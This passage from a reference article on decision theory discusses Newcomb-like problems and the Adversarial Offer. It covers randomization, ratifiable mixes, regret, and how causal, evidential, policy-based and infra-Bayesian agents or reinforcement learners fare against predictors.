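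Neal has a similar complaint about Newcomb's problem. Nozick added an endnote saying that the being leaves the second box empty if it predicts that you will consciously randomize, for instance by tossing a coin or basing your choice on the colour of the next object you see. Neal calls this restriction unmotivated. He says nobody would take seriously a version in which the being withheld the million from anyone whose deliberations involved logarithms.

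Some cases used against CDT depend on the agent being unable to randomize. In the Frustrater, a case from Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?*, an agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has put $100 in B if he expected her to take A, $100 in A if he expected her to take B, and $50 in each if he expected her to take the envelope. Spencer and Wells say that she is rationally required to take the envelope, but they give her only those three options. If she could choose between the boxes by tossing a fair coin, without being penalized for it, she would expect to win $50 on average whatever he had predicted, so their verdict depends on her not having that option.

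Oesterheld agreed with the commenter that a rule against using a particular theory, or against feeling a little wistful, makes a poor test. He denied that a rule about randomizing is like these. An agent who can randomize chooses probabilities for his acts, and those probabilities are part of his behaviour, just as the act is when he can't randomize. Oesterheld would not want to penalize an agent who used a coin only to decide which option to evaluate first, because that doesn't affect what the agent does.

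Another participant in the discussion doubted that the premises were coherent, because a predictor seemingly couldn't be 99% accurate about someone who decides with a device the predictor can't predict. This is correct for an even toss between two boxes, where nobody could be right about the box more than half the time. But a predictor can know an agent's probabilities without knowing how the device will come out. Neal imagines that half of all participants in Newcomb's problem take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the groups apart, and predicts the more likely choice for each person, is right 80% of the time.

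Oesterheld's argument seems stronger. The seller's rule treats any two buyers with the same probabilities alike, whatever theory they follow and however they arrived at it, whereas Neal's rule about logarithms does not. The fairness objection is also weak against a seller who sees the coin and then empties the boxes, since she is responding to something the buyer has visibly done. The rule based on prediction is still oddly sharp. It treats a buyer who takes B1 999 times in a thousand, and B2 the other time, like one who tosses a fair coin, but it treats a buyer who always takes B1 differently.

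### A seller who can only take samples

The commenter asked whether the argument would still work if the predictor could only sample the agent's choice, and Oesterheld said he didn't think so. If the payoff depends only on the act and a finite number of samples, at least one ratifiable mix always exists. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove a general result of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, for decisions whose payoffs depend on the agent's probabilities as well as the act.

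The proof starts from any mix that the buyer might expect to use. Given what this mix implies about the boxes, CDT rates certain acts best, along with any mixture of them. These are the best replies to the expected mix. If the payoffs are continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the buyer's probabilities changes the payoffs as little as you like, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some mix is among its own best replies and is therefore ratifiable.

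Sampling makes the buyer's payoffs continuous in his probabilities. If he takes B2 once in a thousand times and B1 otherwise, two samples of his choice will differ only about 0.2% of the time, so his payoffs hardly change. Under the rule that punishes any randomizing, the same small departure from always taking B1 makes the seller empty both boxes, and the theorem no longer applies. Bell and colleagues think continuity is realistic in many cases. Even a predictor with an agent's source code may be unable to work out the agent's exact probabilities from it, but she can always run the code repeatedly and count how often it makes each choice.

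The following example is this reference's own calculation. The seller draws two independent samples of what the buyer would do. If they agree, she uses them as her prediction and puts $3 in each box that the buyer did not take in the samples. If they differ, she leaves both boxes empty. The buyer's actual choice follows the same probabilities as the samples but is independent of them.

If he always tosses a fair coin to choose a box, her samples agree half the time, and when they do, his toss picks the full box half the time. He therefore gets a full box a quarter of the time and loses $0.25 on average, the same as the deterministic buyer lost in the original offer. So sampling is enough to make a fair toss unprofitable for him. Tossing the coin isn't ratifiable either, because a buyer who knows he will toss would rather decline.

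To find the ratifiable mix, let d be the probability that the buyer declines and q the probability that he takes each box, so that d + 2q = 1. B1 is full if both samples are B2 or both are refusals, which has probability q² + d². B2 is full with the same probability. Buying and declining look equally good when this probability is a third, since 3 × 1/3 − 1 = 0. Solving the two equations gives d ≈ 0.53 and q ≈ 0.24. This is the only ratifiable mix, and a buyer who uses it breaks even on average.

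| The buyer's plan | Chance that a box he buys is full | Average result per offer |
|---|---|---|
| Always take B1 | 0% | −$1.00 |
| Always toss between B1 and B2 | 25% | −$0.25 |
| Decline 53% of the time, otherwise toss | 33% | $0.00 |
| Decline 79% of the time, otherwise toss | 64% | +$0.19 |

The last plan in the table earns the most of any mix, but it isn't ratifiable. A buyer who knew he would follow it would think each box 64% likely to be full and would want to buy one every time. By following only ratifiable plans, he avoids a loss here but also misses a gain.

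If the seller draws more samples and empties the boxes unless they all agree, the ratifiable mix moves towards refusal. With a hundred samples, the buyer declines about 98.9% of the time and still breaks even. If the seller knew the exact probabilities, no ratifiable mix would exist, because the buyer would have to decline every time, but then both boxes would be full and declining would not be ratifiable.

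A buyer who uses a ratifiable mix can't lose money on average if declining is free and his randomizing device is independent of the prediction. Suppose he knows which mix he will use and correctly judges what it implies about the boxes. He must then expect each act in the mix to pay at least $0, because otherwise he would prefer to decline. Since the device is independent of the prediction, its picking B1 is no further evidence about whether B1 is full, so B1 pays on average what he expected. The same is true of every other act in the mix, so the mix as a whole pays at least $0 on average. The seller can still leave him with no ratifiable option.

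Oesterheld added an exception to the existence result, for agents who treat some harms as worse than any amount of ordinary loss. A predictor could take two samples and inflict such a harm if they differed. Any chance of that harm, however small, would outweigh everything else at stake, and there might again be no ratifiable mix. For a buyer who cares only about his average winnings, the protection depends on the seller's sample being independent of his own toss. If her sample comes out the same way as his toss, she can empty the box he is about to take.

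## How should an artificial agent be built if others can predict it?

If the buyer is a computer program, the seller might be able to reproduce its coin toss. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so anyone who has the code and knows the input can run a copy and see what it will choose. The seller writes the offer, so she knows at least that part of the input. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that she could then predict the program perfectly, however it reasons. A deterministic program that followed orthodox CDT would lose its whole dollar each time. In principle, somebody could predict any deterministic physical agent by copying it atom by atom. Nobody has the technology to copy a person that way, but a program can be copied like any other file.

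A causalist could reply that CDT was never meant for predictable agents, so it is unfair to test it on them. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that people would still want a theory that gives good advice to such agents, and they give artificial agents as an example.

### Copying the code without copying the coin

Few programs have to be this predictable. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, argue that artificial agents can almost always randomize independently in practice. To predict an agent that wanted to do so, an adversary would need its source code, the exact state of the machine, from which a pseudo-random number generator computes its numbers, and the exact content of any unpredictable input, such as a video stream or the output of a hardware random number generator. They don't survey deployed systems, but their argument seems right for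 most of them. A language model, for example, computes a probability for each possible next word, and a random number then determines which word is picked. Somebody with a copy of the model can work out the probabilities, but not which word will be picked.

The seller can also predict a randomized choice if she has the random numbers. A pseudo-random generator is a deterministic procedure that starts from a number called the seed. If an operator fixes the seed to make test runs repeatable and the seller learns it, her copy of the buyer will generate the same random numbers as the buyer.

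*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* shows how much this matters with a version of the offer in which the predictor simulates the buyer and puts the $3 in a random box if the copy takes neither. If the buyer and the copy choose a box by tossing separate fair coins, the buyer still earns $0.50 on average. If their coins always match, he always picks the empty box and loses $1, so the best policy is to decline.

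The buyer can profit even if the two tosses are only partly independent. If they match with probability m, he earns 3(1 − m) − 1 = 2 − 3m dollars on average, which is positive when m is below 2/3. If they match 75% of the time, he loses $0.25 on average, as the deterministic buyer does in the original offer.

CDT doesn't recommend declining even when the coins always match. A buyer who expects to decline thinks that his copy declined too, so he gives each box an even chance of holding the $3 and expects to gain $0.50 by buying one. Suspecting that he might be the copy doesn't change this. His choice makes no difference if he is the copy, because he expects the real buyer to decline anyway, and buying a box still looks profitable if he is the real buyer.

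A designer who relies on the coin therefore has to keep the random numbers secret, even if the code is public. Secrecy may still not help much against a seller who can run the code repeatedly. In another version from the same paper, the seller runs four copies of the buyer with independent randomness and leaves both boxes empty unless all four make the same choice. The buyer's best policy is to buy a box less than 5% of the time, which earns about one cent per offer.

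Oesterheld and his co-authors have a more philosophical reservation. They can imagine agents without independent randomness, and they find it odd for a theory of learning to depend on such agents being rare.

### Regret with and without a coin

The Simplified Adversarial Offer has only two options. The safe option pays 1/2. The risky option pays 1 if the agent's program, run on the same problem, chooses the safe option, and 0 otherwise.

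Suppose a deterministic agent could work out every fact about the problem, including its own choice, and always took the better option. If it knew it would choose the safe option, it would know that the risky one pays 1 and choose that instead. If it knew it would choose the risky option, it would know that the risky option pays nothing and choose the safe one. Both possibilities lead to a contradiction, so no such agent can exist. Oesterheld and colleagues use this example to argue that a theory of rational choice shouldn't assume that agents know all the logical consequences of what they know.

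The offer also causes trouble for a common standard in machine learning, that an agent's average regret should shrink to zero over many rounds. Regret is the difference between what the agent earned and what it could have earned by choosing otherwise. A deterministic agent can't meet this standard here because its regret is 1/2 in every round. If it takes the safe option, it gets 1/2 when the risky one would have paid 1, and if it takes the risky option, it gets 0 when the safe one would have paid 1/2.

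A causal decision theorist can escape the Adversarial Offer by randomizing if the payoff depends on a separate run of its program with fresh randomness. If it takes each option half the time, the risky option pays 1 half the time, so both options are worth 1/2 and the agent has no regret on average. But it earns only 1/2, which it could have had by always taking the safe option. If it instead took the safe option three quarters of the time, the risky option would be worth 3/4, and the agent would earn more: 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 3/4 = 0.5625. It would then have regret, though, because the risky option would be worth more than the safe one.

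Oesterheld and colleagues give a starker example based on Newcomb's problem. Let p be the probability that the agent takes the first of two options. The first is worth 1/4 + p/2, and the second is always worth p/4 more than the first. An agent that always takes the first option earns 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4. An agent that always takes the second has no regret but earns only 1/4, so minimizing regret would mean earning as little as possible. They therefore find it implausible that rationality requires agents to randomize to minimize regret.

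### What learning agents settle on

Many artificial agents learn by trial and error instead of applying a decision theory. Bell and colleagues studied value-based reinforcement learners, which estimate each act's expected reward and mostly choose the act with the highest estimate. For these learners too, rewards can depend on the policy, meaning the probabilities with which the learner chooses each act. Suppose a learner keeps trying every act, its estimates become accurate, and it increasingly chooses the act with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable. If another act had a higher expected reward under that policy, the learner would eventually discover this and change its policy.

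A ratifiable policy can be a poor one. In one version of Newcomb's problem, a learner that always takes one box earns 10 per round, and a learner that always takes both earns 5. But for any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more on average than taking one. A learner that usually takes one box but occasionally tries both will therefore gradually switch to always taking both, even though that policy earns less.

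Some learners never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability. A common kind of learner takes the act that currently looks best, except for occasional random trials, so it never mixes evenly and its policy cannot converge. Other value-based learners learn to mix evenly in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their policy. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-option problem in which even a learner that chooses better-looking acts with higher probability almost surely never settles.

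The original Adversarial Offer may be easier for such a learner. If the seller predicts each act with a fixed accuracy and the learner can't randomize unpredictably, this is an ordinary learning problem, as Bell and colleagues note for Newcomb's problem. Buying either box loses $0.25 on average and declining loses nothing, so the learner should come to decline. The learner can go wrong if the seller predicts only the learner's policy and the learner's occasional trials are independently random. A learner that nearly always declines will then find both boxes full when it does try one, so it will start buying more often. The seller will then start predicting that it will buy.

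Bell and colleagues think such situations are common when AI systems deal with people or each other. They cite reports of human drivers bullying cautious self-driving cars, such as by cutting in front of them. The drivers are responding to the cars' general policy, so a trial in which nobody knew that policy would make caution look better than it is. These reports make the setting plausible, but they don't test the theorems.

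The learner that Oesterheld and colleagues propose does not consider what reward an untaken option would have brought. It uses many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. In each round's auction, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the balance of its account. The agent follows the winner's recommendation, and the algorithm subtracts the bid from the winner's account and adds the reward received. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so that one with a bad record can eventually be tested again.

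In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a hypothesis that promises 1 from the risky option loses its bid whenever it wins, because the option pays nothing when the agent takes it. A hypothesis that promises 1/2 from the safe option breaks even, so the agent ends up taking the safe option in nearly every round without randomizing. More generally, if one option always guarantees some amount and the agent can easily identify it, the agent earns at least that amount on average in the long run. A buyer built this way, who can always decline for free, would eventually stop losing money to the seller on average. But he could lose a good deal first, and the theorem doesn't protect him in a single offer. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the theory can help anyone build better real-world systems.

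### Remedies that need no coin

A designer who can't count on independent randomness could change how the agent evaluates its options. One proposal is to have it choose a whole policy and then stick to it. Under what Oesterheld and Conitzer call policy-CDT, the buyer acts on Tuesday as he would have committed himself to act on Monday. He doesn't pay the $0.20 to opt out, because a plan to refuse both deals leaves him $0.20 better off than opting out, whatever the boxes contain.

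Policy-CDT doesn't stop the buyer from buying a box. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, so on Monday buying one of the boxes still has a higher expected value under CDT than buying nothing. The buyer avoids a certain loss of $0.20 but loses $0.25 on average instead. The original offer involves only one decision, so policy-CDT changes nothing there.

Choosing the policy before the seller makes her prediction would work better. A programmer may be able to do this, because a seller who studies the finished code is responding to what the programmer wrote. By CDT's standard, the programmer should then write a program that declines, or one that tosses a coin if the coin is independent and the seller won't punish its use. Stuart Russell and his co-authors have long taken a similar approach to limited computing power, asking which program is best instead of which act. Oesterheld and colleagues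 warn that this may only move the problem to the programmer, whom others might also predict.

Policy-CDT also needs a rule for which earlier moment counts. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine an agent who decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, has a brain scan on Friday, and faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday, with a prediction based on the scan. If the relevant moment is just before his first decision, he should take one box, because on Thursday he would have wanted to commit to it. If he had no decision to make about the peppermint, his first decision would come after the scan, and he should take both boxes. Few causalists would accept that having to decide about a peppermint could change how many boxes he should take.

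Another remedy is to let the buyer use several probability estimates, including one on which B1 is probably empty and one on which B2 is, and judge each option by the estimate that is worst for it. If the seller is 75% likely to have predicted B1 on the first estimate and B2 on the second, buying either box loses $0.25 on average under its worst estimate, so the buyer declines. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that pays $1,000 more on every estimate. The drawback is that he turns down both of two complementary bets, even though one must win. Some philosophers think a rational agent should always accept at least one of them.

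This cautious buyer would also toss the coin if he had one. On either estimate, an independent toss between the boxes is worth at least $0.50, which is more than he gets by declining or in the worst case for either box. If he also thinks the seller might have emptied both boxes because she expected a toss, then in the worst case he loses his dollar by tossing, so he declines again.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a small learning agent built on a related principle. An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't have to assign a probability to every possibility, and it picks the policy with the best expected result in the worst of the possibilities it leaves without one. In one test, each of two arms gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 or 0.7. In risky worlds, the better arm also carried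 a chance of losing 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median total regret was 9.6. An ordinary Bayesian agent that started with the correct probability did equally well, but one that started out believing that only 1% of worlds were risky had a median regret of 609.6. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did worse, with a median regret of 39.6 against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct probability.

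Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. Taking only the opaque box is the better policy if the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, and the agent chose the better policy throughout. But they had told it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and nothing to be pessimistic about. It succeeded because it compared whole policies and accounted for the predictor's response to each. They didn't test it on the Adversarial Offer, and their program handles only small problems in which the state doesn't change, so the results don't show how a deployed system would fare against a seller.

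Risk aversion might be a simpler way to make the buyer decline, but its effect can depend on what she believes was predicted. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) applies it to the Frustrater, in which an agent can take one of two boxes or a safe $40. The agent values an option by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose she thinks it 50% likely that the predictor expected her to take the $40, and 25% likely for each box. She takes the $40, because each box is worth $31.25 to her, compared with $50 to a risk-neutral agent. If she becomes sure enough that the predictor expected her to take the $40, she prefers a box again.

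Solomon doesn't discuss the Adversarial Offer, but his formula gives a similar result there. If f is the probability that a box is full, buying it is worth 3f² − 1 dollars. A buyer who thinks each box has an even chance of being full values it at −$0.25 and declines. But once he knows that he will decline, he thinks each box is at least 75% likely to be full, which makes it worth about $0.69 or more, so he wants to buy. Risk aversion can also lead him to reject a coin toss that would benefit him. If he is sure that the seller expected him to buy a box, he values letting an independent toss choose the box at −$0.25, although it would earn him $0.50 on average.

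EDT declines the original offer without any of these additions, but it is inconsistent in other cases. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, an evidential agent who hasn't yet looked would pay to commit herself to taking one box, because the commitment is evidence that the million is there. Once she has seen the contents, her choice is no longer evidence about them, and she takes both. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this easier to defend than the causal buyer's change of mind between Monday and Tuesday, because she learns something before changing her mind and he doesn't. But Conitzer had earlier published a Dutch book against evidential decision theorists, based on a puzzle about a person who may wake more than once without remembering it.

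A programmer implementing EDT would face a more practical difficulty. The program needs the probability that a box is full given that the program takes that box. The rules of the Adversarial Offer specify this probability, but in other problems the program would have to estimate it. Oesterheld and colleagues know of no formal account of how to assign such probabilities in problems like Newcomb's.
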